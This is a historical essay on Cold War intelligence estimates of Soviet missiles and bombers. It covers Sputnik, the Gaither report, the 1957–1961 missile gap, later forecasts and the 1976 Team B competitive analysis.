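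All this was close to the truth, but it persuaded few people in the press or Congress. Eisenhower was asking them to trust a comparison of the two countries' missile programmes while keeping most of the evidence secret. According to Ryan and Keeley, he had learned from U-2 photographs that the Soviets were not far ahead in ICBMs. In November Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he refused. Few members of Congress had heard the satellite forecasts either. CIA files recorded eight briefings on Soviet missiles to two committees in 1956 and 1957, with no mention of a satellite in any of them. Senator Richard Russell, however, said the agency had kept senior members informed.

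He said that the timing of the American satellite hardly mattered because it served science, but he conceded at the same news conference that the Soviets had possibly gained a great psychological advantage. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, joked that the better American satellite might come with "chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers". On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed about half a ton and carried a dog. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, the outcry in the American press had encouraged them to go ahead with the launch. In the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite, on 6 December, the rocket rose a few feet and exploded.

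### The Gaither report

Four days after the launch of Sputnik 2, a panel of outside experts gave the National Security Council a secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, usually called the Gaither report after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Council had commissioned the study in April 1957, before the first Sputnik launch, as part of a review of fallout shelters, and more than 90 people took part.

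The Security Resources Panel (1957), as the group was officially known, considered much more than shelters. It warned that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground and that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It judged that the Soviets had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development". The panel wanted to increase the first operational force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, and that of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240. It also wanted bombers ready to take off within minutes and a nationwide system of fallout shelters. The programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, when the defence budget was about $38 billion a year.

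The panel acknowledged that its figures for Soviet forces could not be exact, but called their approximate size "well established by the available data". This claim was at least arguable for existing forces. But the critical date of 1959 depended on how quickly the Soviets would deploy a missile they had only just tested, and the data showed very little about that.

Eisenhower had heard the main findings on 4 November. According to the White House's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he replied that American bombers were stronger than the panel suggested and that the dangerous period was about five years away. He gave shelters low priority, although one panel member estimated that they would cost only about $100 for each life they might save. He agreed that the bombers needed dispersing. In January 1958 the Council ordered further reports on defences, retaliatory forces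 and shelters, but did not adopt the programme as a whole. The report still had a long influence. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) ranked it with *NSC 68* among the documents that had most shaped American strategic thinking.

### New institutions, and whether the alarm was useful

The US government created several lasting institutions within a year of Sputnik. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run advanced research that the separate services had been competing over. Congress passed the National Aeronautics and Space Act in July, and NASA, a civilian agency, opened in October. In September Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The National Archives'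 *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) attributes both acts to concern over Soviet competition in high technology.

These results are the main evidence that the alarm did good. American Heritage calls some of the reactions to Sputnik "terribly overblown" but notes that basic research grew from 0.12 per cent of national product in 1953 to 0.38 per cent in 1968. Not all of that growth can be credited to Sputnik, since the magazine measures it from four years before the launch and across two later presidencies. Still, Eisenhower himself gave the defenders of alarm their best argument when he told the Gaither panel that democracies could apparently win public support for long-term efforts only through a crisis, though he disliked "government by crisis". When the National Security Council discussed Soviet missiles in 1958, one speaker suggested that "it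 might be well" to overestimate them.

The argument against the alarm is based on the weapons the armed forces bought. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, counts about a dozen strategic weapon programmes that the government began or accelerated at the same time, and says the government had no sound basis for choosing among them until better intelligence arrived in 1961. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had raised a similar concern about research at the Council meeting of 10 October, when he warned against drawing all of American science into a race to do everything before the Russians did.

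The schools and laboratories were worth having however many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. The fact that Soviet engineers had built a more powerful rocket was enough to justify them. The value of 600 American missiles, however, depended heavily on how many missiles the Soviets would have, and Sputnik provided no evidence about that. Education would therefore have gained most of the same support without the false alarm about Soviet missile numbers, but that alarm contributed a good deal to the arms build-up.

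Some politicians soon wanted more missiles than even the CIA's forecasts seemed to require. In August 1958 Senator Symington told the president, in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, that the CIA was underestimating Soviet missiles and that the American programme was inadequate even if the agency's figures were right.

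## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The missile gap was the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States. It took hold after the Soviet missile test of August 1957 and the launch of Sputnik, and American intelligence agencies did not abandon it until September 1961. At the height of the alarm, they thought the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by mid-1961. The Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers at that point, and the United States was ahead, as it probably had been since 1959.

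### Five hundred missiles

Before Sputnik, US intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961. In December 1957 they moved the expected date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing note *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). They thought trained crews might by then have up to ten prototype missiles at finished launch sites.

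The number 500 appears in the estimate behind that briefing, the CIA's *SNIE 11-10-57* (1957). The agencies wrote that the Soviet programme had an extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. They expected the Soviets to seek a "substantial" capability as fast as possible and "arbitrarily defined" that as 500 missiles in the hands of trained units, a number that was soon treated as a forecast.

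Writers disagree about when the Soviets were expected to have 500 missiles. Stoertz, in his 1968 review for the CIA, gives mid-1960 to mid-1961. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, cites a November 1957 estimate and gives the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 if the Soviets rushed. In August 1958 Dulles told senators that the Soviets would have ten missiles in 1959, or possibly in 1958, and 500 two or three years later. Symington recorded those figures, which allow any date from 1960 to 1962. The forecast counted forward from the first ten missiles, so the date for 500 moved whenever the date for the first ten did.

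Kaplan believes the figure of 500 missiles came from the bomber gap. Air Force analysts had reasoned that the Soviets needed about 500 bombers to hit their targets in the United States. When the bombers failed to appear, he writes, the analysts applied the same number to missiles. The agencies had forecast 500 Bison bombers in January 1957. The match could be a coincidence, since 500 is a round number, but both forecasts rested on the same belief about Soviet aims.

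By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, and the Soviets had fired none for some time. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the agency was missing most of the Soviet tests. Symington gave President Eisenhower two rival counts of long-range firings since the start of 1957, about 80 and about 55. CIA director Allen Dulles had an interagency committee investigate. The committee found no support for Lanphier's claim and guessed that his sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

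Symington had nevertheless noticed a real inconsistency. The United States expected to test-fire about 100 Atlas missiles by the time it had some 64 ready for use. It was hard to see how the Soviets could go from six tests to 500 working missiles in two or three years. Symington concluded that the CIA had undercounted the tests. He did not consider that the forecast of 500 might be far too high. It was, but Dulles's staff took several more months to accept this.

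### How the agencies reached 140 to 200

In August 1959 Dulles reconvened a panel of outside missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. At its previous meeting, in November 1958, the panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July, but the Soviets had carried out 15. The panel decided that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, but it still allowed for 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

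The agencies adopted the slower pace in February 1960, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). They also began to forecast launchers, since a missile without a launch pad and its equipment is of little use at the start of a war, and expected 140 to 200 by mid-1961.

To get this range, the agencies assumed that one large assembly plant was already working and would build up to 15 missiles a month, and that construction crews would finish up to nine launchers a month. These rates gave 35 launchers by mid-1960 and 140 by mid-1961. A second plant, starting six to nine months after the first, would raise the total for mid-1961 to 200. The agencies made no allowance for serious breakdowns, although they noted that such programmes usually had them. Their range therefore covered only the uncertainty over whether the Soviets had one large plant or two, and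 not the possibility that they were building hardly any missiles for use in war.

The agencies wrote that they had also considered how many launchers Soviet leaders would need. They calculated that, to be confident of crippling American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites, the Soviets would want 225 to 470 launchers in 1961, depending on the missile's accuracy and reliability. The CIA's advance copy of the conclusions had put this requirement at 400 to 500. Both versions forecast 140 to 200 launchers, which suggests that the forecast depended more on assumptions about Soviet factories than on the calculated need.

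Similar reasoning worked well for shorter-range missiles. The agencies calculated how many the Soviets would need to hit bases in Europe and Asia, and forecast 250 launchers for mid-1961. Satellite photographs later supported a figure of 250 to 300. The Soviets had a medium-range missile fit to deploy, but their first ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities, and used a supercooled propellant that could not stay in the missile for long.

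The SS-6 was also powerful and reliable, and it became the main rocket of the Soviet space programme. American sensors could measure both qualities in flight, but they revealed little about how awkward the missile was on the ground. The agencies took continued testing as their best evidence that the Soviets would deploy it widely. But Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. American analysts had made the same mistake with the Bison.

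### What each service stood to gain

In August 1960 the agencies stopped giving a common figure. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* described three possible Soviet programmes, and most of the intelligence chiefs each backed one of the three. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the estimates for mid-1961 as 150 launchers from the CIA, 200 from the Air Force and 50 from the Army and Navy. For mid-1963 the estimates were 400, 700 and 200 respectively.

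The table shows each successive estimate's forecast for mid-1961. The last estimate, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), describes the force in September 1961. The June figures and the true number come from a history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint.

| Date of the estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
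|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 | Near 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | No dissent |
| Later evidence | 4 | | |

Each service's estimate favored its own budget. The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs, and a large Soviet missile force meant more targets to hit and more losses to allow for. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and the Navy was building Polaris submarines, whose missiles would be almost impossible to attack at sea. Kaplan points out that, by the Army and Navy estimates, the Soviets could not seriously threaten American bomber bases until about mid-1963, when several of those submarines would be on patrol.

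Officials elsewhere discounted the low figures partly because they could see these motives. According to Kaplan, they also distrusted the Navy because its intelligence office had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. The services with the most accurate figures therefore had little influence on the agreed estimate.

Institutional interest explains the order of the three forecasts better than it explains their size. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast was three times that of the Army and Navy. Those two services had cut their own forecast from about 140 to 50 in the first half of 1960, while their interests stayed the same. During those months, a joint working group checked about 95 suspected launch locations and found no operational site outside the test ranges. The Army and Navy seem to have taken that result more seriously than the other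 forecasters did, though even their forecast was more than twelve times the true number.

### Khrushchev's claims

Soviet leaders encouraged the overestimate. On 5 February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, announced that his country had organised "the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He added that he was describing the real situation, not making a threat. The CIA's experts on Soviet broadcasts studied his claims, and in June two of the agency's leading missile analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, reviewed the experts' analysis. According to Parkinson and Potter, Proctor and Inlow accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

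The agencies repeated the claim in later estimates. In August 1960 they wrote that series production had probably started in early 1959, but admitted they had no direct evidence of its rate. The Army's intelligence chief objected that there was no evidence the Soviets were making more missiles than they needed for tests.

The evidence of deliberate deception is much stronger for the missile gap than for the bomber gap. Khrushchev made a false claim about his own forces, and a Soviet officer later told the CIA that Khrushchev had done so for effect. But his announcement can explain only so much, because the agencies had introduced the figure of 500 missiles 14 months before it and cut their forecast a year after it. Soviet statements had exaggerated the programme since early 1957, as Bird and Bird note, but the missile test and the two Sputniks were real and impressed analysts more.

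Khrushchev's claim mattered because it concerned production, the stage Americans could least observe. The tests had shown that the missile worked, so his statement about the factories sounded plausible, and analysts had no better information.

### Proving a negative

By 1960 the agencies had looked for Soviet ICBM sites for more than two years without finding one in service. They did not treat this as evidence of a small force. In his review for the CIA, Stoertz summarised their rule that a lack of firm evidence of deployment could not be taken to mean there was no deployment.

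The rule had some basis. The U-2 made only 24 flights over the Soviet Union in all, and Eisenhower suspended them for 16 months at the height of the controversy. Large areas remained unphotographed, including Plesetsk in the north, where the Soviets were building an ICBM site.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of absence the more ground it covers. Suppose the Soviets have 20 missile sites, placed without regard to where the planes fly, and photographs cover a share *c* of the country. Each site has a 1 − *c* chance of being missed, so the chance that all 20 are missed is (1 − *c*)²⁰. This is about 12 per cent if the photographs cover 10 per cent of the country, and about one in a million if they cover 50 per cent.

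Twenty sites is a realistic number for this calculation. In September 1961 the agencies assumed eight launchers per complex, so the CIA's forecast of 150 launchers implied about 19 complexes.

Even the 10 per cent search should have lowered the agencies' estimates, though they were right that a blank search was not proof. An analyst who began by thinking that 20 sites and no sites were equally likely should have put the chance of 20 sites at about 11 per cent after the search found none. A blank search was much weaker evidence against a very small force, since a single site would escape a 10 per cent search nine times out of ten and a 50 per cent search half the time.

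Interpreters can also overlook sites that appear in photographs. If they recognise only half of them, 50 per cent coverage is equivalent to 25 per cent, and the chance of missing all 20 rises to about 0.3 per cent. But American planners concentrated on land near railways rather than choosing areas at random, because only trains could move so large a missile. If they were right, finding nothing there was stronger evidence than the formula suggests.

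The calculation fails if an analyst assumes that the sites are wherever nobody has looked. A search will then find nothing whether the Soviets have 20 sites or none, so it provides no information. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, came close to this position. Kaplan describes briefings in which they argued that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Soviets did keep one site, Plesetsk, out of view, but hiding a large force would have been much harder because it would have left traces in many places besides the launch pads.

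To work out what those traces would be, Inlow and his colleagues asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles. He concluded that a Soviet force of 500 would need numerous factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. Gaps in the photographs could explain why nobody had seen the launch pads, but not why there was no sign of this workforce. The Army's intelligence chief made a similar argument in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, but he did not persuade the majority. He wrote that much of the available evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

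British and American intelligence had very similar raw material, perhaps identical, but British estimates of Soviet ICBMs between 1957 and 1961 were more accurate, mainly because the British analysts made different assumptions. Soviet secrecy alone therefore cannot explain why the American figures were so high. For most of the period, British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the kind that could reach Britain, were relatively poor, so the British were not better analysts in general.

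### The Senate and the 1960 election

Officials damaged their credibility when they lowered the forecast. In 1959 Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap. He explained that intelligence officers now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do.

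A week later Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearing, demanded to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles answered that the new figures also reflected better evidence about the Soviet programme. The slow pace of testing was such evidence, but the forecast still relied on guesses about factories and intentions. The senators could not judge this themselves, and the change was convenient for an administration that wanted to limit spending.

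Johnson, Symington and John Kennedy all sought the Democratic nomination in 1960, and all three had criticised Eisenhower's defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes a finding that Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers" over what administration officials told him. It notes that high estimates benefited the Democrats politically and the Air Force institutionally, but draws only cautious conclusions about their motives.

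Kennedy's prediction of a missile gap was wrong chiefly because the official estimate was wrong. The CIA expected the Soviets to have 150 launchers in mid-1961, and Stoertz confirms that its forecast had hardly changed by election day. The American plans that Symington listed in 1958 called for about 65 Atlas missiles in 1961, along with some Titans, another early ICBM. Anyone who compared the CIA's forecast with those plans would have expected the Soviets to be ahead, even without the Air Force's figures.

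Eisenhower doubted the estimate because, unlike most of his critics, he had checked how the earlier forecast of a bomber gap turned out. When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old estimates and reported that they had relied on a second Bison factory that the Soviets never built. The February 1960 forecast also allowed for a second factory that nobody had seen. Eisenhower still had no proof that the new forecast was too high.

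Kennedy beat Vice-President Richard Nixon in November 1960 by a fraction of a percentage point. With a margin that small, the missile gap may have decided the election, but so may many other issues.

### Corona and Penkovsky

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, ending the flights over the Soviet Union. His targets had included the ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter believe that photographs from a completed flight would have revealed launch facilities at both sites and might have undermined the high forecasts a year sooner.

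Their replacement was Corona, a secret satellite programme that Eisenhower had approved in February 1958. The satellites photographed the ground from orbit and dropped the film back to earth in capsules. After a long series of failures, the fourteenth launch succeeded in August 1960. That one satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though its photographs were much less detailed. A second successful flight, in December, photographed the site at Plesetsk.

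Analysts were also learning about a new missile. On 25 October 1960 Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet rocket forces, had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed many flights from Moscow to the ICBM test range, followed by three months without a launch. They gradually worked out that a missile had exploded there, killing or injuring hundreds of people. The missile was not an SS-6, and launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were testing a smaller design, the SS-7, whose fuel could be stored. The new design gave the agencies a reason to think that the Soviets might have skipped the SS-6.

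Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, gave the most direct testimony. He had contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. In a report of 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax and said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a huge ICBM programme that hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles because so much of their economy was working towards them.

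Penkovsky had told the agencies what to expect, but they did not rely on his word alone. In June 1961 they lowered their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 50 and 100 launchers, and acknowledged for the first time that they might have found so little because there was little to find. Most of the remaining correction came after satellite photographs from June and July identified two ICBM complexes and showed that many other suspected sites had none. On 21 September the agencies lowered their estimate again, to between 10 and 25 launchers.

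By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They now knew of five confirmed or possible complexes. Two were in places nobody had suspected, which justified some of the earlier caution about unseen territory. But five complexes in about half of the likely area implied only about ten in all. The agencies assumed that eight to twelve would be under construction by the end of the year, and forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the Soviets actually had 91. Once the analysts could count sites in a known share of the country, they were well able to forecast two years ahead.

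The Air Force's intelligence chief still disagreed. He believed the Soviets had deployed about 50 launchers by mid-1961 and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

### The American build-up, Berlin and Cuba

The United States did not cut its missile programme to match the new estimate. In 1958, according to Symington, it had planned to have 120 to 130 ICBMs by 1962. It had set no number for the Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM then in development that could be kept in an underground silo and launched at short notice. In March 1961, six months before the correction, Kennedy asked Congress for more capacity to build Minutemen and for faster work on Polaris. The United States eventually built a force of about 1,000 Minutemen, more than twice as many missiles as the CIA, in its inflated 1960 forecast, had expected the Soviets to deploy by mid-1963.

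The correction may still have helped to limit the programme. The military writer John D. Gresham reports that SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, was pressing for some 10,000 Minutemen. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, wanted to size the force against the Soviet one, and knowing how few ICBMs the Soviets had made it easier for him to refuse Power's number. Even without a gap, the administration had reasons to build a large force, since it wanted missiles that could survive an attack and expected the Soviets to build many more of their own. In 1967 McNamara acknowledged that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

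The new estimate came during a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev had demanded since 1958 that the Western powers give up their position in the city, and his supposed lead in missiles made the demand more frightening. On 25 September 1961, four days after the agencies approved the secret estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop published its main finding. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that after a Soviet attack, American forces could do at least as much damage in return. Khrushchev had already withdrawn his latest deadline on 17 October, four days before the speech that some accounts credit with ending the crisis. Alsop's column may have influenced him, though he had other reasons to withdraw it.

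The shortage of ICBMs also helps explain why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union had hundreds of medium-range missiles that could hit Europe but very few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. From Cuba, the medium-range missiles could reach American cities. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, and historians disagree about which motive mattered more.

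## Soviet missiles after 1961 and the Team B dispute

Once American satellites were photographing the Soviet Union regularly, intelligence agencies could count its ICBM launchers with few mistakes. Their long-range forecasts were still poor. They had earlier overestimated the Soviet force, but through most of the 1960s they expected a much smaller one than the Soviet Union went on to build. Critics used these underestimates against the agencies in the 1970s, and in 1976 the CIA let a group of those critics, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet aims.

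### Forecasts that fell short

The figures in the table come from Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. He had drafted estimates at the CIA and later helped negotiate arms limits with the Soviet Union, so he was not a neutral observer of the disputes that followed.

| Date of the estimate | ICBM launchers forecast | Forecast for | Actual number | Shortfall from the top of the range |
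|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 | 1969 | 858 | 18% |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | Mid-1970 | 1,371 | 49% |
| October 1965 | 500–800 | Mid-1970 | 1,371 | 42% |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 | Mid-1975 | 1,601 | 38% |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | Mid-1976 | 1,601 | 25% |

In its dissent from the 1964 estimate, even Air Force intelligence, which usually gave the highest figures, expected only 600 to 900 launchers in 1970. Forecasts for the next year or two were much more accurate. The agencies correctly predicted the force of 1963 to 1965 in 1963 and the near future in 1966.

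Missiles aimed at Europe and Asia followed the same pattern. In June 1961 the agencies expected the Soviet medium- and intermediate-range force to level off at 275 to 300 launchers. They raised that figure three times in less than two years. In March 1963, with about 600 launchers finished and 75 more under construction, they forecast 700 to 750, and the force peaked at 709.

Satellites could detect launchers under construction, so analysts could reliably forecast the size of the Soviet force in the near future. Its size five years ahead depended on decisions that Soviet leaders had not yet carried out or, in some cases, even made. For these longer forecasts, analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would stop building once it had enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 they wrote, without dissent, that they did not think it aimed to match the American total. They also had reason to distrust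 high estimates after the embarrassment of the missile gap.

The analysts were correct that a few hundred protected missiles could deter an attack. But the United States, whose main aim was also deterrence, was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders followed American theories of deterrence, when American behaviour would have been a better guide to Soviet decisions.

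*The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, a CIA review of February 1976 that Garthoff reprints, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the agencies had been good at detecting new weapons and monitoring their deployment, but that the estimators of the 1960s had given too much weight to the difficulties facing the Soviet Union and too little to the political and military pressure there to keep building.

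### Wohlstetter and the arms race

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had made his name at RAND, used this record in a public argument in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 1974. Many supporters of arms control believed that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces, built more weapons in response and so drove an arms race. To test the first part of this claim, Wohlstetter took 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile launchers and bombers that secretaries of defense had given Congress from 1962 on, and compared them with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The real number was above the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases (96 per cent) and above the top of the range in 42 (82 per cent).

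The secretaries relied on the national estimates, so the table above shows roughly how large the ICBM errors were. However, the 51 cases were not independent, because officials forecast the same few programmes year after year on the same assumption about Soviet aims. One bad assumption could therefore produce dozens of low forecasts.

Critics objected to Wohlstetter's selection of forecasts. His sample began after the missile gap had been discredited, so it excluded the largest overestimates of the Cold War. It also covered numbers of launchers and bombers but left out missile defences and multiple warheads, which the agencies had overestimated. In the late 1960s they had said the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 missile defence launchers. It never built more than a small system around Moscow, and a 1972 treaty then restricted such defences. The CIA's 1976 review agreed that the estimators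 had overrated Soviet willingness to deploy them. Wohlstetter had disproved the claim that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces, but his sample could not show that it usually underestimated them.

The other dispute was about what counts as an arms race. Wohlstetter pointed out that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since the early 1960s, after adjusting for inflation, and questioned how a country could be racing while spending less. His critics replied that the competition had moved from quantity to quality, and Garthoff's figures support the critics. The United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 between 1968 and 1972. The Americans had stopped adding launchers because they were fitting each missile with several warheads that could hit separate targets. In 1980 they still had more warheads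 than the Soviet Union, 9,200 to 6,000.

Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, accepted Wohlstetter's complaint that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. But he thought the popular belief in a race was reasonable, because each country treated the other as its main adversary and watched its weapons programmes with almost desperate attention. By that definition, two countries can be in a race even if each often misjudges the other's speed.

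### How Team B worked

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, took up the complaint about low forecasts in August 1975. Its chairman, George Anderson, a retired admiral, asked President Gerald Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis" of Soviet forces. William Colby, then director of the CIA, delayed this by suggesting that the board first examine an estimate already in preparation. The board found that estimate weak and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed.

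According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), three outside panels examined the same secret data as the government analysts who were preparing the regular estimate for 1976. One panel studied missile accuracy, another air defence. The third, on Soviet objectives, caused the controversy, and the name Team B usually refers to that panel alone.

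Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led that panel. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, the main author of *NSC 68*, and Paul Wolfowitz, then an official at the arms control agency. The introduction to its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says that the organisers chose people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel's task was to see whether the data could support a more threatening account of Soviet aims. It had twelve weeks, which its members admitted was too short.

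The committee said the technical panels and the government analysts learned from each other. The meetings on Soviet objectives were less productive, partly because the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate senior, articulate opponents. Details soon leaked to the press. The committee supported using outside critics, but concluded that choosing members from one side of the argument had decided the outcome in advance. Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker.

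### Soviet aims

Team B's central charge was that American analysts were mirror-imaging, assuming that Soviet leaders shared their view of nuclear war as mutual suicide. In Team B's view, those leaders wanted forces that could fight and win a nuclear war, and sought superiority over the United States as part of a long campaign for world domination. The team wrote that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly, and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. It did not expect the Soviet economy to hold the military programme back.

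Team B's claims about Soviet military doctrine were well supported. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, cites Soviet military journals that discussed nuclear weapons as a means of victory and gave little attention to mutual deterrence. The CIA's own April 1981 survey of Soviet forces also described a doctrine that called for forces able to fight and win. But armies plan to win wars that their governments hope to avoid, so the journals were weak evidence that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war or would take greater risks as a result.

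Later events did not fit Team B's forecast. In 1982 CIA analysts found that Soviet defence spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown. Soviet leaders had slowed their build-up at about the time Team B was describing it as relentless. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began a special alert for a surprise American attack, which is hard to reconcile with confidence in Soviet superiority. Ten years after the report, Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Garthoff accepts that the evidence still does not fully establish what earlier Soviet leaders believed, but he knows of none showing that they thought they could win.

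### Missile accuracy

The United States kept its Minuteman ICBMs in hardened silos, which a warhead could destroy only by landing close to them. A warhead's effectiveness against such a target is roughly proportional to *Y*^(2/3)/*C*², where *Y* is its explosive yield and *C* its typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight. A modest error in estimating Soviet accuracy could change whether the whole Minuteman force appeared likely to survive an attack.

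Team B complained that the agencies had underestimated how quickly Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate, and it was right about the early 1970s. But it overestimated the accuracy of the newest Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The agencies made the same mistake after Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than they had expected. In 1978 they judged that Minuteman would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981, and politicians began to speak of a "window of vulnerability". Analysts discovered the error in 1983, and the agencies later moved the date to the early 1990s.

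Garthoff attributes the agencies' mistake to the test results, not to Team B's arguments. The alarm also depended on considering only the silos. The agencies had pointed out since 1973 that American deterrence would survive the loss of Minuteman because the United States also had missile submarines and bombers.

### The Backfire bomber

American analysts agreed that the new Soviet Backfire bomber could attack targets in Europe, China and the surrounding seas. They disagreed about whether it also threatened the United States, a question that affected whether arms talks should count it as a strategic weapon. Most of the intelligence agencies thought it could fly about 2,800 miles out and return without refuelling. A newer CIA analysis put that distance at 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles.

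Team B considered this dispute irrelevant because every Backfire observed by then had a probe for refuelling in flight. The United States counted its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber even though it needed refuelling to reach Soviet targets. Team B concluded that the Backfire clearly had intercontinental capability and that the Soviets would probably build about 500 by early 1984.

The Soviet Union had 235 Backfires in 1984, less than half the forecast, and used them for the regional missions that the CIA had expected. Team B had itself noted evidence for this role, including that the Soviets had few tankers, had practised little refuelling and did not send the aircraft to Arctic bases. Team B had been formed to expose mirror-imaging, but it made the same error when it set this evidence aside partly because of American plans for the FB-111.

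### Anti-submarine warfare

American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. The agencies had forecast that it would have little success at this for at least ten years. Team B objected that the Soviets were spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without sound, such as by magnetism or the waves submarines leave at the surface. American scientists understood some of these methods poorly, so a firm negative forecast ten years ahead was hard to justify.

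This was a fair criticism of the agencies' confidence, but Team B's next inference was much weaker. Because the Soviets had spent so much, its members found it "difficult to understand" why no working system had appeared, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. Officers at the Strategic Air Command had argued similarly about hidden ICBMs during the missile gap. The more likely explanation was that the research had failed. The CIA's 1981 survey still found that Soviet forces could not locate submarines in the open ocean, and Garthoff confirms that the threat never arose.

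### The building at Semipalatinsk

Team B was also worried about beam weapons, which would destroy incoming missiles with lasers or streams of charged particles. It wrote that the scale of the Soviet effort was "difficult to overestimate". Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, was one of the officials who had briefed the team. After he retired in 1977, he argued publicly that the Soviets were close to a particle-beam weapon and that Semipalatinsk, a nuclear test range, was one of their main centres for researching it.

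Satellites had photographed a large, heavily built structure and huge steel spheres there. Nobody in American intelligence knew what the spheres were for. Keegan and his supporters suggested that the spheres could contain nuclear explosions, whose energy would power the beam. Other analysts doubted it, and physicists pointed out that the earth's magnetic field would bend a beam of charged particles on its way to a target.

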